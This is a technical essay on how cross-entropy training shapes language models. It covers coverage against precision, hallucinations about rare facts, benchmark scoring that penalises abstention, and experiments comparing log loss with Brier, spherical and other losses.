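Log loss has no upper limit, so the most serious mistake under cross-entropy is to give almost no probability to text that does occur. Every tenfold cut in a token's probability adds 2.3 to the loss each time the token appears. Giving probability to text that never occurs is a much milder error, because it raises the loss only by taking probability away from text that does occur. A model that puts 1% of its probability on nonsense has a regret of 0.01, compared with 0.082 for a model that gives a probability of one in a million to a continuation with a true probability of 1% and shares out the rest correctly.

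Because log loss is local, it treats all the tokens that did not occur alike. Suppose a leaflet reads "Take one tablet every day", and the model gave a probability of 0.1 to "morning" and 0.1 to "hour". "Morning" would have been harmless and "hour" could lead to an overdose, but training pushes both scores down by the same amount. The two tokens can still end up with different probabilities, because other leaflets may use "morning" and very few use "hour", but the loss separates harmless variations from dangerous errors only as far as the people who wrote the text did.

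Each token in the training text counts once in the average, so an error also matters in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose 10% of the tokens are computer code and 0.1% are drug doses. If the model halves the probability of the correct token at every dose, the average loss rises by 0.001 × 0.693 = 0.0007. Lowering the probability of the correct token throughout the code by 0.7%, for example from 0.500 to about 0.4965, raises the average loss by the same amount. A model with limited capacity will therefore reduce its loss more by improving slightly at code than by getting doses right, unless its developers add more drug leaflets to the training text.

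Developers therefore set priorities when they choose the mixture of sources. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) describes how the developers of OLMo 2, a family of openly released language models, first trained them on a large mixture of mostly web text, then switched to a smaller, higher-quality mixture for a short second stage. In doing so, the developers decided which text the models should predict well, and they would have had to make that decision under any loss.

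The mixture also determines the true probabilities, so even a model with unlimited capacity would reflect the choice of mixture. Suppose medical texts never continue the phrase "antibiotics work against" with "colds", while forum posts do so one time in ten. The true probability of "colds" is then 5% if the two sources supply the phrase equally often, and 9% if nine in ten examples come from forums.

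### Coverage against precision

Suppose a passage has three valid continuations, with true probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Model A keeps their probabilities in the right proportions but assigns a fifth of its total probability to nonsense. Model B assigns no probability to nonsense, but it also assigns almost none to the third continuation.

| | First | Second | Third | Nonsense | Log-loss regret | Brier regret |
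|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.223 | 0.057 |
| Model B | 0.55 | 0.449 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.367 | 0.015 |

Model A has a better average log loss than model B but a worse Brier score. B has the lower log loss nine times out of ten, by about 0.32 when the first continuation occurs and 0.34 when the second does. But when the third occurs, B's loss is 6.91 and A's is 2.53, which outweighs B's smaller advantages on the other two. Model A could produce nonsense up to 30% of the time and still have the lower average log loss.

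The Brier regret of 0.057 assumes that A puts all 0.20 of its nonsense probability on a single token. If A spreads the 0.20 over thousands of tokens instead, the squares of those probabilities sum to almost zero and the regret falls to 0.017. B then has only a slightly better Brier score than A. Log loss doesn't depend on how A spreads the nonsense probability.

Model A has good coverage, meaning that it gives a reasonable probability to everything people write, while Model B has good precision, meaning that its output is nearly always valid. Someone who generates a single continuation will prefer B, particularly for long passages, because over ten such choices in a row A would have only an 11% chance of producing no nonsense. Model A is the better choice for someone who needs the third continuation, perhaps because it is a rare diagnosis or a phrase from a minority dialect.

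Zucchet and Linderman use the standard term "mode-covering" for the KL divergence that cross-entropy minimises. Swapping the model's and the text's probabilities gives the "mode-seeking" version. In the example, the mode-seeking version is 0.10 for B but infinite for A, because A gives probability to text that never occurs. A developer who cares most about precision might want to minimise this version, but calculating it requires the true probability of each token, and a body of text contains only the tokens that somebody wrote.

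### A model's uncertainty matches its loss

The preference for coverage measurably affects the model's uncertainty. The entropy of a forecast is the average log loss it would have if its probabilities were correct, so the vaguer the forecast, the higher its entropy. Zucchet and Linderman prove that once cross-entropy training has converged, a language model's average entropy equals its actual average loss on the training text.

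The proof involves multiplying all of the model's raw scores by the same factor. A factor slightly above 1 makes every forecast more confident, and one slightly below 1 makes every forecast less confident. Once training settles, neither change can reduce the loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to the factor is zero. This slope is the average raw score under the model's own probabilities minus the average raw score of the tokens that occurred. It also equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy, so the cross-entropy and the entropy must be equal.

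Model B is an example of what this rules out. Its entropy is 0.70 but its expected loss is 1.31, so it is much more confident than it should be. If its forecasts were like this everywhere, shrinking all the raw scores would reduce the loss, so training would not stop there.

The loss is also the sum of the text's entropy and the model's regret. A trained model that can't match the text must therefore be more uncertain than the text, on average, by exactly its regret.

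Large models usually stop training before they have converged, so the result might not have held in practice. Zucchet and Linderman tested it on OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, which was possible because the developers had released the training data. They averaged each model's entropy and loss over about two million tokens. After pretraining, the two matched closely on the pretraining text. The larger models had a lower loss and, as predicted, a lower entropy. Eight older models called Pythia, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, showed the same match.

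A model's entropy matches its loss on the text it last trained on. After the developers fine-tuned the OLMo 2 models on example responses, entropy matched loss on those responses but no longer on the pretraining text. The choice of data therefore determines how uncertain the model is, as well as its priorities.

Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pretrained models tend to give too much probability to text that doesn't occur, rather than to likely tokens. The equation alone doesn't show where the extra probability goes. A model that gave one third to each of the three valid continuations would also satisfy it, with an entropy and a loss both equal to 1.10, and would never produce nonsense. The equation also holds only on average over all contexts, so a model could satisfy it while being overconfident about some subjects and too vague about others.

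### False statements about rare facts

Some of the probability that a model gives to text that never occurs goes to plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that pretraining leads to hallucinations even if the training text contains no errors.

Suppose a fifth of the statements in a source of text give the birthdays of people whose birthdays are missing from the training sample. A model that gave such statements almost no probability would have a very high loss on new text from the source. But the model has no information about which of the 365 possible dates is right for each person. It minimizes its expected loss by giving these statements a fifth of its probability, spread evenly over the dates, so 364/365 of that fifth goes to false statements. When the model generates text, nearly 20% of its statements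 will be false, although every statement it learned from was true.

Kalai and colleagues generalise this by using the model as a judge of whether statements are valid. The judge faces a test in which half the statements are true ones from the source and half are random falsehoods. It accepts a statement if the model's probability for it is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. If V is the number of valid statements, then:

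share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of the test judged wrongly − V/E − δ

In the birthday example, the judge rejects every true birthday the model never saw. These make up a fifth of the true half of the test, so the judge gets at least 10% of the test wrong, and doubling this gives the 20%. The term V/E is only 1/364 because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

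The loss enters through the last term, δ, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and how often the source produces them. This makes δ a weak measure of miscalibration. If the total were too high or too low, scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements to correct it would reduce the cross-entropy. So δ should be close to zero at the end of pretraining, provided the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

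The number of facts that appear exactly once in a sample can be used to estimate how many are missing from it. If many facts have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Kalai and Vempala, used it in an earlier version of the argument. Kalai and colleagues extend it to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of the examples in a training set of 100 million state a birthday that appears only once, their formula implies that the share of the model's answers that are false will be at least 18% minus δ. With a million examples, the minimum falls to about 8% minus δ, because the allowance for chance is larger.

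The theorem assumes that the right answers are random and unrelated, so no pattern could help the model work out a birthday from other facts. It also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way and that the training text is accurate. Kalai and colleagues expect real models to make more errors than they would under these assumptions, since real text contains mistakes and can state the same fact in many ways. They also classify each response as either valid or wrong, so a birthday that is off by a day counts as much as an invented medical history.

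A model can make mistakes because of its design as well as a lack of data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old kind of model that predicts each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only the words "out of" to make its prediction. If the two sentences are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time.

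Other losses lead to these false statements too. If a model has no information about a birthday, every strictly proper loss has its lowest expected value when the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, notes that minimising a variety of losses leads to calibration. Losses differ in how heavily they penalise a refusal to guess. Suppose the model was certain that a text would say "I don't know", but the text gives a person's birthday. The model's log loss is infinite, compared with 5.9 for an even spread over the dates, while its Brier score is only 2, compared with 0.997.

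Kalai and colleagues don't think hallucinations are inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never make a false statement, but it would be a badly calibrated model of the text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, makes the same point. On this view, a model that never hallucinates must give up the calibration that cross-entropy rewards.

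Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model that ever produces a statement that wasn't in its training data will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data doesn't remove the problem. If at most one in a thousand of the unseen statements is true, a model that gives any probability to unseen statements has at least a 99.9% chance of giving some to a false one. There is a 95% chance that at least 98% of the probability it gives to unseen statements goes to false ones.

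The result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, given the training data. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can get sums right that it has never seen. Das and Srivastava also prove a weaker version that allows the probabilities to differ by a limited factor. In this framework, a "fact" is anything the source of the text could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia is therefore hallucinating when it makes a true statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, while Wikipedia's errors count as facts.

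They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews to see whether the relationship holds outside these assumptions. They judged about 900 of the outputs by hand and used four language models as judges. The share of outputs that didn't look like reviews rose and fell closely with the share that were new. However, this tested whether the text was plausible, not whether it was true.

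Both arguments imply that a model without access to the missing facts cannot make new claims and also avoid false ones. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work with the similar conclusion that a model that generalises beyond its training text either produces invalid text or fails to produce the full range of valid text. Cross-entropy pretraining favours covering the full range of valid text over avoiding invalid text, just as it favoured model A over model B.

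### Stating the penalty for a wrong answer

Later training can teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with even a tiny chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so developers who compare models by their test scores will tend to choose the ones that guess.

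They propose including the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is positive exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point if t is 0.5, 3 points if it is 0.75 and 9 points if it is 0.9. The level t is a decision threshold like the one Alice used for her umbrella, except that whoever sets the test announces it.

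Kalai and colleagues tested whether scoring with and without a stated penalty for errors would reward a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. They used 4,326 factual questions and four models from late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Without a stated penalty, the method reduced errors but also lowered all four models' accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the questions stated a scoring rule equivalent to losing 1 point for an error, the method raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and also improved the other three models' scores.

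Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more often when the penalty was higher, but not nearly often enough.

The proposal doesn't remove the value judgement, since someone still has to choose t. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question and on who is asking. They argue that a stated threshold makes the grading fair even if the number is arbitrary. A model that adapts to any stated threshold could also be the best one for every user. But, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people hardly ever state a threshold in ordinary use.

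### Probabilities of text and probabilities of facts

A model that gives each possible birthday a probability of 1/365 has forecast the text well, but if it then generates one of those dates, it has made a bad statement of fact. In *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, Wagner and Abend (2025) argue that researchers often confuse several things a token's probability could represent.

One of their examples is a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time, and that writers mention heads more readily than tails, so that 70% of the texts about it say "heads". The right probability for "heads" then depends on the question:

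| Question | Right probability for "heads" |
|---|---|
| How will this text continue? | 0.7 |
| How will the coin land? | 0.6 |
| What is the best single guess? | 1 |

The last answer is 1 because always saying heads gives the highest expected accuracy, 60%. A model that said heads 60% of the time and tails 40% of the time would be right only 52% of the time.

Cross-entropy pretraining optimizes for the first of these. The answer would match the second only if the training text consisted of faithful reports of events, in proportion to how often the events happen. People don't write like that. Wagner and Abend cite research which found that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

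Even when a text is accurate, its probability differs from the probability of the fact it states, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. To find the probability that a model gives to a coin landing heads, a researcher would have to add up the probabilities of every sentence that means it. Asking the model for a percentage avoids this sum. But if the model writes "60%", that forecast is separate from the probability it gave to writing "60%", and pretraining never scored the forecast against how the coin landed.

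By Schervish's theorem, log loss gives heavy weight to decisions with thresholds near 0 and 1, but in pretraining these are decisions about which token comes next. A program that compresses text depends on such forecasts. A patient who asks about a drug dose has a threshold for the risk that the dose is wrong, and the loss contains no term for that risk. How the loss affects the patient depends on how accurately people have written about doses and how much of that writing the developers included in the training data.

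### The case for cross-entropy

One can accept all this and still defend cross-entropy. The best defence is that nobody knows during pretraining what people will later use the model for, and that a model faithful to the text gives them the most to work with.

In the earlier example, a person who can recognise nonsense can discard it from model A's output. The remaining continuations then have probabilities of 0.40/0.80, 0.32/0.80 and 0.08/0.80, which equal the true values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Filtering cannot repair model B, which almost never produces the third continuation. Someone who wanted that continuation would need about 12 samples from model A but about 1,000 from model B. Removing unwanted text is often easier than restoring text that a model has nearly ruled out, so it makes sense to penalise exclusion heavily while the model's uses are still unknown. Painsky and Wornell's bound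 supports this, since a small regret under log loss limits the regret under many other losses.

Cross-entropy is also practical to compute. For a single token, it has only a small advantage over the Brier score, because the model has already calculated the probability of every token in its vocabulary, which is all the Brier score needs. For whole passages the advantage is enormous, as it was for the knockout tournament. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible passages of 100 tokens. The Brier score would need a probability for each passage, while cross-entropy needs only the probabilities of the 100 tokens that occurred.

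This is a good reason to choose cross-entropy for a general-purpose model, but it relies on the judgement that leaving out something people write is worse than adding something they don't. It also relies on somebody being able to remove the additions later, which is easy when they are gibberish. But if model A's extra 0.20 consisted of wrong birthdays for people whose real birthdays never appeared in the training text, a filter trained on the same text could not pick them out, and a user would have to look up the dates elsewhere.

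## What happens when the loss is changed: experiments on language models

Training two language models on the same text, one with cross-entropy and one with a different loss, can show how much cross-entropy shapes a model. If the other loss is also strictly proper, the best possible predictions are still the true frequencies of the text, so the models can differ only in how far training has left them from those frequencies. An improper loss is minimized by other predictions, so the models would differ even with unlimited capacity and data.

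### Brier and spherical scores for each token

Computing a Brier score for a whole passage would require a probability for every possible passage. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by scoring one token at a time and adding up the Brier or spherical losses.

This loss is strictly proper. The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a model that gives every token the correct probability also gives every passage the correct probability. But the loss isn't equivalent to the Brier score for whole passages, because Brier rankings depend on how the grader groups the questions, as in the example of New York and Tokyo.

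Shao and colleagues believed they were the first to train text generators with a scoring rule other than log loss. They began with models trained from scratch, two for translating English into German or French and one for summarising news articles. On all three tasks, the models trained with log loss improved fastest and ended with the best results. Those trained with the spherical score came second, and those trained with the Brier score came last.

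Differences in the gradients may partly explain this order. At the start of training, a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives each token a probability of about 1/32,000. The gradient on the correct token's raw score is then almost 1 in size under log loss, about 0.006 under the spherical score and about 0.00006 under the Brier score. Training software usually rescales gradients, which makes up for a difference in overall size but not for the Brier score's weak response to outcomes to which a model gives a very low probability, as in the fraud example. Shao and colleagues also point out that their settings, such as the learning rate, came from earlier work with log loss and might not suit the other two scores.

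They then tried the other losses in fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. The LLaMA figures are averages over four translation tasks, after fine-tuning on 52,000 examples of instructions and responses:

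| Model | Log loss | Brier score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, English to German | 27.6 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Translation model, English to French | 41.9 | 42.5 | 42.1 |
| LLaMA-7B (7 billion parameters) | 17.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-13B (13 billion parameters) | 20.7 | 22.4 | 22.1 |

The gains for LLaMA-7B are large, at over 3 points. On a set of open-ended questions, the models fine-tuned with the Brier and spherical scores were better at reasoning and extracting information, but the model fine-tuned with log loss was better at creative writing, role-play and science.

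For the English-German translation model, Shao and colleagues also tracked all three scores during fine-tuning. Training with the Brier or spherical score improved both of those scores and BLEU, but made the log score much worse. One would expect this if the losses ranked errors differently, because the model could lower its Brier score by allowing errors that log loss penalizes heavily.

BLEU can't settle which ranking is better, because it also reflects a choice about which errors matter. It can give a correct paraphrase a low score, and it penalizes a wrong number no more than a wrong article. Shao and colleagues also scored only one translation of each sentence, chosen by searching for a highly probable one. Their scores therefore didn't measure whether a model gave reasonable probability to other good translations, which log loss rewards.

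Another of their experiments shows more directly how a bounded loss can affect training. Engineers often prevent overconfidence by training a model on slightly blurred targets, which is called label smoothing. With 100 possible tokens, for example, the target might be 0.901 for the correct one and 0.001 for each of the others. A model that predicts the correct token with certainty then has an infinite expected log loss. Its expected loss is only 0.0099 above the minimum under the Brier score, and about 0.0001 above it under the spherical score, so training with either score does little to move the model toward the blurred target.

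Shao and colleagues trained models with label smoothing on small datasets for translating ten languages into English, and reached an average BLEU of 33.9. Fine-tuning with the plain Brier score lowered it to 33.6. When they applied smoothing to the Brier score as well, and added a logarithmic penalty for tokens whose probability had fallen below the smoothed target, an error the Brier score hardly penalises, BLEU rose to 34.5.

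### Losses that reward certainty

Other researchers have replaced the logarithm with another function of the observed token's probability, which keeps the loss local. Log loss is essentially the only strictly proper local loss for three or more outcomes, so all of these replacements are improper.

The simplest loss is minus p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that occurred. Apart from a constant, this is the absolute error from the rain example, and it too rewards a model for being more certain than the frequencies justify. Suppose again that 80% of texts name Canberra as the capital of Australia, 15% Sydney and 5% Melbourne. A model that matches these frequencies gives the observed token an average probability of 0.8² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.665. A model that is certain of Canberra averages 0.8, so its loss is lower.

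Minus p belongs to a family of losses that multiply the log-loss gradient for each observed token by pᵃ. Setting a to 0 gives log loss, and setting it to 1 gives minus p. For any a below 1, the best predictions are proportional to the true probabilities raised to the power 1/(1 − a):

| Value of a | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 0 (log loss) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
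| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| 1 (minus p) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

People who use language models can already get the same effect by changing the temperature, a number by which the software divides the raw scores before it generates text. Dividing by t raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to one. With enough capacity, data and training, a model from this family would therefore make the same predictions as one trained with log loss and run at a temperature of 1 − a. To show that the new loss does more than change the temperature, an experimenter has to compare a model trained with it to a log-loss model at several temperatures.

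### Minus p with strong and weak starting models

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a range of models with log loss and with minus p. They found that the better loss depended on how well the model could already predict the training examples. The table includes the average probability that models gave to the tokens in those examples before fine-tuning. The puzzles involve words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters.

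| Task and starting model | Average probability before fine-tuning | Score with log loss | Score with minus p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medicine, Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.5 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2 | 0 |

A token with a probability of 0.01 has a hundredth of the influence on training under minus p that it has under log loss. Li and colleagues argue that this helps a strong model, because worked solutions can be thousands of tokens long and the few tokens to which such a model gives a low probability are mostly noise. In the puzzles, the model gives almost every correct token a very low probability, so it learns almost nothing under minus p.

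One experiment tested this explanation by keeping log loss but leaving out every token with a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then scored 38.2 in mathematics, slightly more than with minus p. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from ignoring unlikely tokens rather than from the exact shape of the loss. Model size had a similar effect in general instruction-following. With Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, log loss produced the preferred answers at the smallest size and minus p at the largest.

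Surprising tokens can also be the ones worth learning. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, compared the two losses on worked solutions of different lengths. The longest came from a model that reasons at length before it answers, and they often contain words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where the model doubts a step or tries another method. Each cell gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, first with log loss and then with minus p:

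| Starting model | Short solutions (426 tokens on average) | Medium (1,337 tokens) | Long (9,062 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.8, 37.4 | 42.8, 44.1 | 45.6, 40.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.3, 43.0 | 47.5, 48.4 | 56.1, 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9, 33.9 | 39.2, 39.6 | 46.4, 17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.3, 21.8 | 29.2, 29.6 | 30.3, 23.3 |

All four models did much better with minus p than with log loss when trained on the short solutions, and worse when trained on the long ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that the long solutions depend on unlikely tokens at which the reasoning changes direction or stops, and that models don't learn these properly under minus p. After training on long solutions, Qwen2.5-7B wrote answers averaging 29,000 tokens under minus p, compared with 14,000 under log loss. But the two Qwen3 models wrote shorter answers under minus p, so a failure to stop can't explain the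 worse results in every case.

The short solutions also came from a different source than the long ones, and Yu and colleagues trained on them for one pass instead of three. They used the same learning rate and other settings for both losses, without tuning them for each one.

Temperature could account for part of minus p's advantage on short solutions. Yu and colleagues generated the mathematics answers at a temperature of 1, at which a model trained with log loss still produces some of its less likely tokens, while a model trained with minus p has already learned to avoid them. They also tested the models trained on medium-length solutions on three benchmarks covering science, general reasoning and coding, at a temperature of 0.6. On these, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored higher with log loss (23.5 against 20.0), and the 4-billion-parameter one did almost equally well with either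 loss. Since the subjects changed along with the temperature, we can't tell from these results which of the two made the difference.

Minus p also reduced the variety of the answers. With medium-length solutions, it gave Qwen3-4B slightly higher average accuracy than log loss did, but the model solved only 62.5% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 69.6% under log loss. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar drop, while the other two models changed by about a percentage point. Someone who can check 16 answers would probably prefer log loss, though minus p might be better for someone who reads only one.

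### Adjusting the balance between coverage and precision

Log loss favours coverage. In the earlier example, it favoured model A, which produced some nonsense but also every valid continuation. Several groups have modified cross-entropy to give coverage more or less weight.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, changed the loss during pretraining. They trained models with 1 to 20 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then trained three of them on another 100 billion tokens, followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. One version of the loss increased the gradient for tokens with middling probabilities by up to 14%, which made the model's predictions sharper. Another reduced that gradient by up to 19%, which made the predictions more spread out. A third kept the usual gradient but penalized the model for assigning probability to tokens outside its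 100 most likely choices.

After pretraining, all versions predicted text about equally well, and differences on other tests were small. At 1 billion parameters, the sharper version scored 33.1 on reasoning and 29.0 on knowledge, compared with 32.9 and 29.6 for ordinary cross-entropy.

The differences became clearer during reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues found that in the models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, the sharper version did better than the more spread-out one, both in average accuracy and in the chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts. One might have expected the reverse, since reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts and the spread-out version tries more approaches. That version quickly lost its variety during reinforcement learning, and its answers became much shorter. In the 10-billion-parameter model, penalising unlikely tokens worked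 best.

These results weaken the argument that a pretrained model with wide coverage is the best starting point for later training. They come from fairly small models and from mathematics, where software can check each answer. A developer who wants a model to preserve minority dialects or rare diagnoses can't conclude from them that sharper predictions are harmless.

Raising the temperature is the usual way to get more variety from a finished model, but it also makes nonsense more likely. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, therefore tried to increase coverage through the loss. They fine-tuned Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to write stories from prompts. Precision is the share of its stories that resemble human ones, and recall is the share of human stories that resemble something it writes:

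| Loss | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 81.4% | 8.9% |
| Gradient multiplied by the square root of p (a = 0.5) | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| Gradient multiplied by p to the power −0.4 | 54.2% | 11.9% |
| λ-PR, their new loss | 81.3% | 12.6% |

The λ-PR loss stops pushing a token's probability up once it passes a set limit, so training concentrates on the less likely tokens. In this test it increased recall with almost no drop in precision. With two larger Llama models it raised recall more, from 8.1% to 19.0% and from 4.4% to 26.9%, but precision fell by 17 and 26 percentage points.

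Verine and colleagues found that losses designed for coverage could usually reach a higher recall than log loss did at any temperature, without losing precision. On short programming problems the gain was only about three percentage points. They also report that the new losses could be less stable in training.

The measure of recall for programming is the chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts minus the chance of solving it in one, so it can rise just because single attempts get worse. With the power of −0.4, Olmo-1B's recall rose from 36.6% to 46.1%, but the share of problems it solved in 100 attempts fell slightly, from 78.6% to 76.2%. For a fine-tuned Llama model, the same loss increased that share from 47.8% to 51.6%.

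Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested λ-PR again on six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and found much larger drops in quality. Another language model graded the models' short stories from 0 to 5. Mistral-12B's stories scored 4.8 after fine-tuning with cross-entropy but 2.5 with λ-PR. The comparison may be unfair to λ-PR, because Klypa and Cherednichenko used the original paper's settings for it but ran tests to choose the settings for their own loss, TOFU.

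TOFU gives extra weight to tokens that the model underestimates, and it discourages overconfidence. With Mistral-12B, it cut the overlap between different stories for the same prompt from 22.5 to 12.7 on a scale of 0 to 100, while quality fell only from 4.8 to 4.6. The trade-off was larger on one set of school mathematics problems. With TOFU, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 88.0% of the problems at least once in several attempts, up from 81.7% with cross-entropy, but the average success rate per attempt fell from 60.1% to 46.8%.

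Klypa and Cherednichenko also analysed GEM, an earlier loss for increasing variety. They proved that it has the same gradients as cross-entropy calculated at a lower temperature. With enough training, a GEM model would match a cross-entropy model run at a higher temperature. Fine-tuning usually stops before that point, so the two methods produce different models in practice. Any advantage GEM has over raising the temperature must therefore come from the path that training takes.

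### Comparing longer stretches of text

*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) applies something like the Brier score to several tokens at once. The model being trained generates a few eight-token continuations of a text, and a fixed copy of the original model converts each one into a long list of numbers, called features. The loss is based on the squared distance between the average features of these continuations and the features of the real text.

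If the continuations are one token long and the features only record which token it is, the loss is the model's Brier regret plus a term that doesn't depend on the model. With longer continuations, the loss is strictly proper if the features are detailed enough to distinguish any two probability distributions over continuations. Jelassi and colleagues think their features come close to this but haven't shown it.

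They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100,000 programming questions. The table shows the best results for each method, averaged over several coding benchmarks, apart from cross-entropy, which they measured on examples held back from training:

| Method | Cross-entropy on new examples | Solved with the most likely answer | Solved in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.338 | 48.4% | 71.5% |
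| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.289 | 48.3% | 72.8% |
| Feature matching | 0.207 | 54.8% | 77.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarded for passing tests | 0.774 | 53.5% | 75.2% |

Feature matching led to a lower cross-entropy on new examples than training on cross-entropy itself. Some versions included a small amount of cross-entropy in the loss, but feature matching alone still reached a cross-entropy of about 0.25. By contrast, the log score of Shao and colleagues' translation model got worse as its Brier score improved.

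A different ranking of errors can't explain why feature matching had the lower cross-entropy. If ordinary fine-tuning had found the model with the lowest cross-entropy on new text, no other method could have beaten it by that measure, so it must have stopped too early, overfitted its examples or settled on a poor solution. Feature matching also changes more than the loss. The model trains on its own continuations as well as on human text, and each update takes longer. In translation, feature matching again had the lower cross-entropy, 1.670 against 1.782. On raw code without questions, the two methods had almost the same cross-entropy, 0.499 and 0.501, but feature matching solved 54.8% of problems with its most likely answer, compared with 50.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

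### Separating the possible causes

A difference between two models trained with different losses can have at least four causes, and each would disappear under different conditions:

| Cause of the difference | What would remove it |
|---|---|
| The losses rank errors differently | Enough data, and a model that can express the true probabilities |
| One loss trains the model faster | Longer training |
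| The settings suit one loss better | Separate tuning for each loss |
| One loss is improper | Using a strictly proper loss instead, or in some cases changing the temperature |

Shao and colleagues' log score fell while the Brier and spherical scores improved, which is the best evidence for the first cause. The Brier score's poor results in training from scratch could come from slow learning or unsuitable settings. The experiments with minus p and λ-PR changed the training target, so they can't show how much it matters that strictly proper losses rank errors differently. They do show that the choice of loss can favour people who need one good answer over people who can check many, or the reverse.

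A cleaner experiment would use text generated by an existing language model, so that the true probability of every token is known. The experimenter would train new models of several sizes on this text, separately with log loss, the Brier score and the spherical score. They would use the same amount of computation to tune the settings for each loss, and train until none of the models improved. Repeating each run from different random starting points would show how much of the difference between losses was due to chance.

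The experimenter would then grade every model under all three losses. If the models differ because the losses rank errors differently, each model should do best under the loss that trained it, and the differences should shrink as the models become large enough to match the source. If one model does best under all three, the others have probably not finished learning or have unsuitable settings. The experimenter should compare any model trained with an improper loss to the log-loss model at a full range of temperatures, on tasks that call for a single answer and on tasks that allow many attempts.

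## Whether measuring accuracy alone avoids a value judgement

The experiments on language models compared the models by what people might want from them, such as good translations or correct solutions. One could instead ask which model's probabilities are closer to the truth. If the idea of accuracy alone determined how to measure closeness, an engineer could use that measure without favouring anyone. Several philosophers have looked for such a measure, mostly to explain what makes a person's beliefs rational. Others have asked whether a technical choice counts as a value judgement just because it helps some people more than others.

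### Judging beliefs by their accuracy

Epistemic utility theory uses the mathematics of decision theory to compare states of belief instead of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains that a typical argument combines a claim about what a measure of the value of beliefs must be like with a general rule of rational choice. Together they imply a rule about what to believe. The beliefs are usually credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. Veritists hold that only accuracy gives a credence its value, so a credence is better the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if the claim is false.

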